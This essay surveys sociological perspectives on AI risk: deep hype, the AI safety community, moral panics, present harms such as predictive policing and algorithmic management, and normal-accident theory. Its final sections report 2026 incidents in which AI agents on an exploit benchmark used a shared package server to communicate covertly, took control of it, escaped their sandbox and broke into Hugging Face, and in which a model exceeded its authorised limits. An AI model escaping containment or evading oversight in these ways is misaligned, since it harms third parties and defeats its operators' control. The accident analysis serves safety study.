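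Harro van Lente, who helped found the sociology of expectations in the 1990s, described how a promise about a technology becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. For example, Moore's law forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and chip makers treated this forecast as a timetable because each expected its competitors to keep to it. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert argued that investors who can't calculate the future act on a believable story about it.

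An investor who hears that AI will soon do most office work can't check the claim, but she could miss a large profit if it is true and she doesn't invest. If she invests, her money pays for staff and computers, the staff produce an impressive demonstration, and the demonstration helps attract the next investor. Warnings can also attract money and attention. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone may get a grant to study how to prevent it, and a senator who repeats the warning gets into the news.

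Forecasts that serve interests can still come true. Moore's law held for decades, partly because so many people spent money to make it hold.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype doesn't last long, because the product soon arrives and either works or disappoints. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about AGI aren't tested this way because they concern the whole of civilisation and have no fixed date, which he calls "deep hype". He lists nine uncertainties, drawn from statements and documents by AGI's main promoters. Four are about the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

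Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the vagueness helps the promoters. Unlike a company that promises a new kind of insulin, which fails if the insulin doesn't work, a company that promises AGI can change the definition. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits. He also thinks fear helps sell AI. He borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow present problems, and argues that such worries make the people who build AI look like its responsible guardians. One of his examples is Worldcoin, an identity and payments venture co-founded by Sam Altman, which offers to solve problems that OpenAI, the company Altman runs, may create.

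This explains well why vague promises last, but it doesn't show that they are false. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although he acknowledges elsewhere that researchers disagree about this. He doesn't explain how he chose the statements. His theory also covers Altman's warnings and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down would cost lives and amount to "a form of murder". If alarm and enthusiasm both count as deep hype, it is hard to see what an AI leader could say that would be evidence against the theory.

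### How extinction became a respectable subject

In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk at the University of Edinburgh, Galanos looks at rivalry between groups of experts. Between 2014 and 2018, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debates, though they had little or no experience programming AI. Many researchers in symbolic AI, who write explicit rules for machines to follow, criticised such scenarios because they remembered that earlier exaggeration had led to funding cuts. Researchers who worked on neural networks had avoided the label "AI" for similar reasons. They took it up again after their methods succeeded, and one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, became a leading voice on existential risk.

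Galanos's history shows that the meaning of "AI risk" depends partly on who wins arguments within the profession. But the sceptics had interests too, since researchers in symbolic AI were losing money and prestige to neural networks. The complaint that Hawking and Musk lack expertise in AI doesn't apply to Hinton, who knows the technology as well as anyone.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the people who worry about extinction. It analyses four of the field's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how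 to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. A typical member might join a student group, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and then take a job at an AI company. The paper argues that anyone evaluating the community's claims has to understand how its moral convictions and claims to knowledge became fused.

Money helped the community grow. In 2022 a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave it large grants. In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used the fund's money to take time off from teaching, and that they treated it like any other grant without asking about the ideas behind it. She and her colleagues also saw forum members advise one another not to mention links with effective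 altruism. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she added that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, some of whom already hold the community's views when they arrive.

These are good reasons to ask who pays for a warning. However, most scientific fields recruit students, award prizes and have their own jargon. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so they can't show that this one is more closed than, say, climate science or their own field. Money doesn't explain everything either, because the community kept growing after FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Émile Torres, a former member and now one of its harshest critics, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation even for the AI companies. Torres said the companies' founders really believed that superintelligence would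 bring either utopia or ruin.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the arguments in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they found by searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers made bold claims with little support, described AI as if it were a person, and said little about the companies and infrastructure that a runaway AI would depend on. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but the reviewers note that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals, and their search came nearly two years before AI agents broke out of company tests in 2026.

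### Moral panics and chosen dangers

The older theory of moral panics could strengthen the case that the alarm has social causes. Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) describes how British newspapers exaggerated the violence of fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside resorts in the 1960s. Magistrates and politicians demanded tougher measures, and the young people became "folk devils" whom the public could blame for wider changes it disliked. Later sociologists added that a moral panic usually rises and fades quickly.

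A critic who calls the fear of AI a moral panic has to identify a folk devil and show that the reaction is out of proportion, and both are difficult. Cohen could compare the headlines with what had happened on the beaches, but nobody has a comparable record of a future catastrophe, so a critic who calls the fear disproportionate is already assuming that it isn't justified. The heads of AI companies would also be unusual folk devils, because they are rich and issue some of the warnings themselves, whereas Cohen's teenagers had little power and didn't run the campaign against them. The theory probably suits particular scares better, such as a week of headlines about one chatbot.

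In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that because nobody can worry about everything, groups pick out the dangers that support their way of life and help them blame people they already distrust. They didn't claim that the dangers were imaginary. On this theory, longtermists would fear extinction because they care most about future generations, campaigners for social justice would fear discrimination, and investors like Andreessen would fear regulation.

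That pattern looks plausible, but to show it, researchers would have to find that people with the same technical knowledge fear different things depending on their group, and preferably that their fears change when they change groups. Otherwise the cause may run the other way, with people joining the AI safety community because they are already worried. The theory also applies to sociologists who use it, since those who blame the alarm on corporate greed have picked a danger that suits their own field.

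### Are warnings a form of advertising?

The bluntest version of the argument is that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton made this case in September 2026 in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* He said that talk of existential risk from inside Anthropic or OpenAI supports the idea that AI will revolutionise everything, which is "beneficial for companies that are looking for immense investment". He also objected to stories about rogue AI because they draw attention away from the company that built it. The presenter disclosed during the interview that Anthropic gives money to NPR.

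Fear of unemployment can also benefit employers. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* argues that companies use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay and more intense work. Some companies that said they had replaced staff with AI later quietly hired people again.

The left-wing writer Leigh Phillips answers the advertising argument in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. He accepts that the technology industry has a long record of hype, from cryptocurrency to the metaverse, but points out that the wolf does come at the end of the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He adds that many of the people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, among them independent academics, the governor of the Bank of England and the British government's AI Security Institute. Such warnings also predate today's AI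 companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines might come to dominate people.

The advertising theory also does not easily explain how AI companies responded to California's bill SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety helped to draft it, and Bareis and colleagues describe it as alarmist in tone. It would have required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for catastrophic harm. If alarm were mainly a sales technique, the companies should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The governor vetoed it in 2024. One possible explanation is that companies prefer general warnings, which require nothing of them, to specific rules.

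### What companies and employees gave up in 2026

Sacrifices people made because of the fear are more useful evidence than their statements. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model.

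Advertising is a poor explanation for these pauses, because they leave expensive computers idle while competitors catch up. Self-interest in a broader sense can still explain them. OpenAI had already harmed another company and could expect lawsuits and new laws if it did so again, so a short pause may have been cheaper. But a company that stops work because it fears liability must think its systems could do real damage. Pauses made for this reason therefore support the fear of accidents, though not necessarily the fear of extinction.

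OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model that exceeds its instructions is unlikely to attract customers, though one that is too powerful might. A cynic can still point to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of possible misuse, received a lot of publicity and released the full model nine months later. Calling a product "too dangerous" can also be a flattering way to say it isn't ready, and outsiders would need to see the test results to rule this out.

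Self-interest explains Jacob Coxon's resignation least well. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" and saying this wasn't a marketing stunt. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up shares that could have been worth a lot. He gained attention, and former insiders can often find work with safety organisations, but staying would probably have paid better. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have also given up careers for mistaken beliefs. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, was still at Anthropic when Phillips wrote about them. Someone with that view could reasonably stay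 to make the company safer if he expects it to continue without him.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence than a resignation, because people who sign a letter usually keep their jobs. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) found that earlier campaigns by AI workers had succeeded because the workers shared a culture and were hard to replace. Being hard to replace also makes signing safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI companies were moving dangerously fast, so an employee there could ask for a slower pace without defying him. Amodei's appeal is consistent with self-interest, since a company near the front keeps its position if all companies slow down together.

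The shared culture also affects how much an outsider can learn from the number of signatures. If *n* people each estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 100 signatories, that is about nine people if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but people who read the same forums and learned from the same teachers are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

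### Why an interested party can still be right

A roofer who says a roof leaks wants to be paid for the repair, but a look in the attic will show whether he is right. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, an essay itself critical of the AI industry, makes the related point that calling something hype is a technical claim about what is feasible.

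A source's motives still affect how strongly its warnings count as evidence. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real. If companies would warn about it 90 percent of the time when it is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 25 percent. If warnings are good for business, so that companies would issue them 80 percent of the time even without any danger, the same warning should raise it only to about 11 percent. The sales motive means the warning provides almost no evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10 percent. Critics are therefore wrong to infer from the motive that the danger is invented.

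The interests of the people making a claim matter most when nobody else can check it, which is often the case in AI safety. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main result. The sample was small and Navaie assessed it alone, but even the upper end of his margin of error puts the share of papers citing such a check at about 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

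The companies' reassurances deserve the same suspicion, because they also profit when customers and regulators believe a problem is solved. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which left the decision to the company that was losing money from the pause.

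## The sociological case that present harms matter most

Many sociologists agree that AI is dangerous, but they focus first on the people it has already harmed. They argue that AI sorts people for jobs, loans and police attention, gives more power to whoever owns the systems, and makes it harder to find out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Sorting, power and accountability

In *Field Theory*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) makes this case using the work of her discipline's founders. Max Weber described modern life as an "iron cage" of calculation and efficiency, and Nelson finds the same logic in software that tracks Amazon's warehouse workers and Uber's drivers. In 1902, W. E. B. Du Bois documented how automation displaced Black craftspeople in the United States. He argued that new technology deepens inequality when the workers it affects have no political protection.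 Nelson adds that an automated judgement made in one part of life can affect others. A low credit score, for example, can keep someone from getting a flat or a job as well as a loan.

Nelson disputes the common claim that AI systems are too complicated for anyone to question their decisions, arguing that companies choose to deploy systems they don't fully understand and keep the details secret because secrecy is profitable. This argument is convincing for a rating formula that a company could readily publish, but less so for large language models, since even their developers often can't explain a particular answer. However, a manager still decides whether to let such a model screen job applicants, and can be held accountable for that decision.

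Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade made the argument about power in "The Society of Algorithms" (2021). They describe a "coding elite" that controls software and data, and a "cybertariat" whose badly paid or unpaid work keeps the systems running. "How is digitization changing work", an essay by a colleague of theirs, accepts that software has changed even the work of truck and taxi drivers, but argues that analysts conclude too quickly that coders rule everyone else. The objection seems right about most programmers. A programmer at Uber may write the rule that sets a driver's pay, but her employer decides what the rule is for and can dismiss her too.

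The journal *Socius* published a collection on these questions in 2024. In *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, the collection's editors, Joyce and Cruz, ask sociologists to study the hype around AI, its place in everyday life and the changes that would make it fairer. Also in the collection, Law and McCall (2024) distinguish safety-based from equity-based approaches to AI policy and argue that the safety approach is dominant but inadequate.

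Sociologists disagree with engineers partly over what "safety" covers. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) argues that a system's safety depends on bureaucracy, labour, social conventions and power as well as its design. For instance, a hospital program may correctly flag a patient at risk but won't help if the ward has too few nurses to respond. In *A Sociological Eye on AI*, Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) cite Simon Lindgren's related warning about "bias bias", the habit of treating racism or sexism in AI as a technical fault that engineers can correct. A police force could make its facial recognition equally accurate for every group and still use it mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

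### When an app is the manager

Algorithmic management means using software to do a supervisor's work. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of the research, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin found that employers use algorithms to restrict and recommend what workers do, to record and rate how they do it, and to replace or reward them. Human supervisors do all of this too, but they can't watch everyone at once, and workers can argue with them.

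Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers for *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), using interviews and posts from drivers' online forums. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and couldn't see the destination first, so they couldn't avoid trips that would lose them money. Drivers who declined too many requests or received low ratings risked losing access to the app. Uber classified them as independent contractors but controlled much of their work as an employer would.

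In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman described a platform for skilled freelancers that replaced a rating people could understand with a score calculated in secret. It did so because so many freelancers had excellent ratings that clients could no longer tell them apart. Freelancers then saw their scores rise and fall without knowing why. Some experimented to find out what affected the score. Others, especially those who depended on the platform for their income and had seen their score drop, did less on the platform to avoid lowering it further.

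Rahman's study also shows that people will manipulate a score once they know how it works, so publishing the formula may not be the best remedy. A right of appeal to someone who can explain and correct a score may help workers more. Software can be fairer than a supervisor who gives the best shifts to his friends. Studies like these explain well how control works, but they can't show how many workers it harms, and drivers with complaints may be more likely to post on a forum.

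### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017) reports on two and a half years of research in the Los Angeles Police Department. She interviewed and observed 75 people, and went back to 31 of them to see how the technology spread. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and watched analysts at work. Some divisions adopted the new tools during her research, so she could compare their work before and after.

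One programme, Operation LASER, gave points to people whom the police considered likely to commit violent crimes. A person received five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point. Officers paid special attention to people with high scores, which led to more contacts and therefore more points. One officer said that he might stop such a person for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next.

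If officers stopped a man once every two weeks and no points expired, he would gain 26 points in a year from the stops alone, more than the 20 he would get for meeting all four of the other criteria. His score would then largely measure how often the police had stopped him, but an officer might read it as a measure of how dangerous he was.

The department also used PredPol, commercial software that predicted where crimes would happen from the type, place and time of past ones. Officers received maps marked with small boxes and were encouraged to spend their spare time there. Many officers weren't impressed and told Brayne they already knew where the crime was. But on one drive, a sergeant went to a box in an area he didn't consider dangerous to see why the software had flagged it.

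Brayne thought the points and maps mostly put numbers on what officers already did, and that the bigger change was in whom the police could watch. A platform made by Palantir linked a suspect to relatives, colleagues, cars and telephone numbers, so people entered the database without ever having met a police officer. Cameras recorded the number plate of every passing car. One detective said that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught." He could see how often other officers had searched for a name, and he took frequent searches as a sign of guilt.

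The police did not accept the same surveillance for themselves. Their cars could report their location every five seconds, but the equipment was switched off because the officers' union objected. This supports the sociologists' claim about power better than any statistic in the study, because the technology could have tracked both groups and only the officers had an organisation strong enough to refuse it.

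An ethnography of one department can't show whether predictive policing makes arrests more biased overall. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, describes a test in Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned officers patrol areas chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of the three had helped found PredPol, so an independent repetition would be useful. Because the analysts and the algorithm used similar crime records, the trial couldn't detect a bias they shared. Brayne herself thinks data could reduce bias if it replaced vague suspicion of racial minorities.

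Los Angeles ended LASER in 2019, after the city's police inspector general criticised how the department ran it, and dropped PredPol in 2020. Neither was anything like frontier AI, and a clerk could have added up LASER's points on paper. Sociologists can take this as support for their view, because it means a system doesn't have to be advanced to do harm.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have collected most of the evidence on AI and employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford use American payroll records in research known as "Canaries". In August 2026 they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their first paper, a year earlier, had put the relative decline at 13 percent. They aren't claiming that AI has reduced employment in general, and the title of the update begins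 "No Widespread Displacement".

The 19 percent is a gap between groups, and doesn't mean 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group grew by 10 percent, for example, a fall of only about 11 percent in the exposed group would produce the same gap. Employers could cause such a fall by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* that software engineers received more feedback on their code when they sat near their teammates. A company whose experienced staff stayed at home after the pandemic might therefore hire fewer beginners even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues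 reported in 2025 that their pattern remained when they left out jobs that people can do remotely. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could explain part of it.

Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the Stanford result. Suppose 20 of every 100 young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs. If that number falls by 19 percent, about four of them have to look elsewhere. If three find other work, graduate unemployment rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations.

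Sociologists would want to know what happened to those three. They count as employed, but they may have worse jobs than they trained for. A first job is where people learn a profession and meet those who later recommend them, so losing it can affect them for years. Graduates with rich parents can wait for a better offer, while others have to take whatever job they can find.

Sociologists also ask who decides which tasks a machine takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work Nelson cites, show that automation's effect on wages depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. When computers took over routine work from accounting clerks, the remaining work needed more skill, so wages rose and employment fell. For inventory clerks, computers removed more of the skilled work, so wages fell and employment rose. In *The System of Professions* (1988),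 the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that occupations compete for control over tasks. Doctors can use licensing laws to keep a task for themselves even if software can do it, but call-centre workers usually can't.

### Do warnings about extinction distract the public?

If present harms matter most, talk of extinction might do damage by drawing attention away from them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an appeal that *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts and replies to. The claim that talk of extinction distracts people is about how they react, so researchers can test it, though critics often present it as obvious.

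Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did so in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much impact each would have.

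The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction theory were right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows how the headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate risks | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
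|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, experiment 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, experiment 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, experiment 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, experiment 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, experiment 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

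Only one result fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise. Its published figures imply that the effect was between roughly −0.2 and +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. A small distraction effect is still possible, but participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

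The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. They can't show what happens after years of such coverage, and by 2024 even the control group had probably heard a good deal about AI and extinction. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another.

### Lawmakers and funders

Parliaments and foundations have to choose between subjects, because they can't spend the same hour of committee time or the same grant on two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

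Some events fit that argument. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the priorities it listed were weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, which are hardly speculative fears about the distant future. The government was also trying to attract AI investment, so it might have dropped bias anyway.

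According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), critics would have to show that talk of existential risk caused a change, such as more investment in AI, and that this change took attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for some of the change is the success of ChatGPT, which could have increased both investment and fear. The paper concedes that talk of extinction can distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and plays down current harms. Researchers could test the effect on institutions by counting grants, hearings and regulators' staff before and after major warnings, and by checking whether work on discrimination shrank or merely grew more slowly.

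### What present harms reveal about future ones

Critics of the sociologists' position point out that evidence of present harm is little help in estimating the size of future harm. No one can tell from Brayne's research whether a system built in 2030 will escape its operators' control. The claim that present harms matter most requires comparing them with future ones, which most of these sociologists don't attempt.

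*Big Bang, Low Bar* relies on the precautionary argument that a bad enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A harm that is certain to affect 10,000 people has the same expected number of victims as a 1 in 100,000 chance of harming a billion. Certainty alone therefore doesn't determine which problem should come first.

Sociologists can reply that a government also has to consider what its money will achieve. It can give drivers a right of appeal, see whether wrongful deactivations fall, and change the rule if they don't. Nobody can check in the same way whether a grant has reduced the risk of extinction. This is a good reason to spend money on reducing present harms, but it could lead governments to neglect dangers that are hard to measure.

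Present harms also provide some evidence about institutions. If a company hides how it rates its drivers, or a police force keeps using a score that partly measures its own behaviour, outsiders have less reason to trust similar organisations with more powerful systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing kinds of AI could themselves increase other existential risks. For example, software far less intelligent than a person could spread false reports during a nuclear crisis.

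Some remedies would help with both kinds of harm, including outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and clear legal liability. Others, such as equalizing error rates in a hiring program or improving the containment of a frontier model, would help with only one. A regulator with 50 inspectors would still have to divide them between warehouses and AI laboratories.

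## The sociological case that serious AI accidents should be expected

The police scores and rating systems in the last section mostly did what their owners wanted. Other sociologists study systems that produce unintended results, and some argue that certain organisations will have serious accidents from time to time even if everyone in them is competent. Their argument supports some of the larger fears about AI without relying on a forecast of superintelligence.

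### Perrow's two dimensions

In 1979 much of the reactor core at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and turned his analysis into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia article, traces the meltdown to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours later hadn't seen what was wrong.

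Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from how the system was built, although it may be very rare. He looks at two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't directly see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

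| | Predictable interactions | Unforeseen interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | dams, railways | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, post offices | universities, research firms |

Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled, so engineers may be unable to stop the water when one fails, but they can usually understand why it failed. Universities are complex, but a dean can find a substitute for a missing lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Perrow thought society should abandon, scale back or redesign any complex, tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people at once. He put research firms in the safer, loosely coupled group, but he was writing before a research firm could run thousands of experiments that act on their own.

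### How organisations get used to warnings

Perrow didn't think most accidents were normal in his sense. He counted the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which killed seven astronauts, as a preventable accident caused by large mistakes. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why capable engineers and managers had made those mistakes.

A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's boosters failed in cold weather. Engineers had been finding damaged seals after flights since 1981. Each time, they studied the damage and decided it was within an acceptable margin, and each safe return seemed to confirm the decision. On the night before the launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against flying in such cold. Managers wanted proof that it was dangerous, which the engineers couldn't give. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed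 the rules. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept warning signs as routine.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) shows how routine such exceptions were. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let it fly with problems that weren't fully resolved.

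The German sociologist Ulrich Beck was more interested in what happens afterwards. He used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for the way modern institutions create dangers that nobody has to answer for. For example, if twelve factories pollute a river and a court wants to know whose waste made a particular child ill, all twelve may escape liability because nobody has proved any one factory's share.

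### The high-reliability reply and Sagan's test

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few disasters. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even a junior sailor who sees a problem on the deck can stop a landing. The researchers attributed these organisations' good record to four features: leaders give safety as much weight as performance, people at every level share a culture of reliability, staff study small errors closely, and important functions have backups.

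Dulac and colleagues think both theories are flawed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart, so it supports Perrow as much as his critics. The critics also observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather, and the crews knew nearly everything technical about their work. But Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove the hazard.

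Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces took great care and no American nuclear weapon had exploded by accident. Sagan nevertheless found that Perrow's theory explained the records better. Training was often ineffective, and units often failed to learn from accidents because the lessons would have embarrassed them or harmed their interests.

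Some safety measures created dangers of their own. The air force kept a bomber circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications with the base failed, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it could have destroyed the base and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

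Sagan's book is strong evidence that careful organisations have more close calls than they admit, but weaker evidence that disaster is inevitable, because none of the close calls he found ended in disaster.

### Why AI systems may be prone to accidents

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems meet Perrow's conditions even better than nuclear plants do. Operators often can't tell why a system produced a particular output. The systems also act so fast that a human supervisor may notice an error too late. Automatic safeguards add more parts that can fail, and may encourage the supervisor to trust the system too much. Developers have deadlines, and may not want to share details of an accident with competitors.

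Maas made exceptions for some uses of AI. A biased sentencing program does harm, but judges and officials act on its output slowly enough to catch some errors. In healthcare and transport, even rivals share an interest in safety and can exchange lessons. He was most worried about military and cyber systems, where speed is an advantage and opponents try to cause errors. He expected few warnings before a large accident, because people may not recognise a near miss in a system they don't understand.

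Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) also apply Perrow's theory to AI and stress that accidents can have trivial causes. Each small fault is harmless alone, but such faults happen so often that sooner or later several will coincide.

### The Hugging Face incident

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide the best-documented test of these ideas. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It believed the agents were isolated because each ran in its own closed environment without direct internet access. They could get software only from an internal package server, but they all shared that server.

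The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives an unusually full account of what its staff noticed.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to agents using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the test run didn't need to stop |
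| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server, which had crashed | Rebuilt the server, closed the known holes and withdrew a password that many agents had shared |
| 7 July | No new alert | Restarted the cyber tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, contacted Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

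The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week later, when it warned Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

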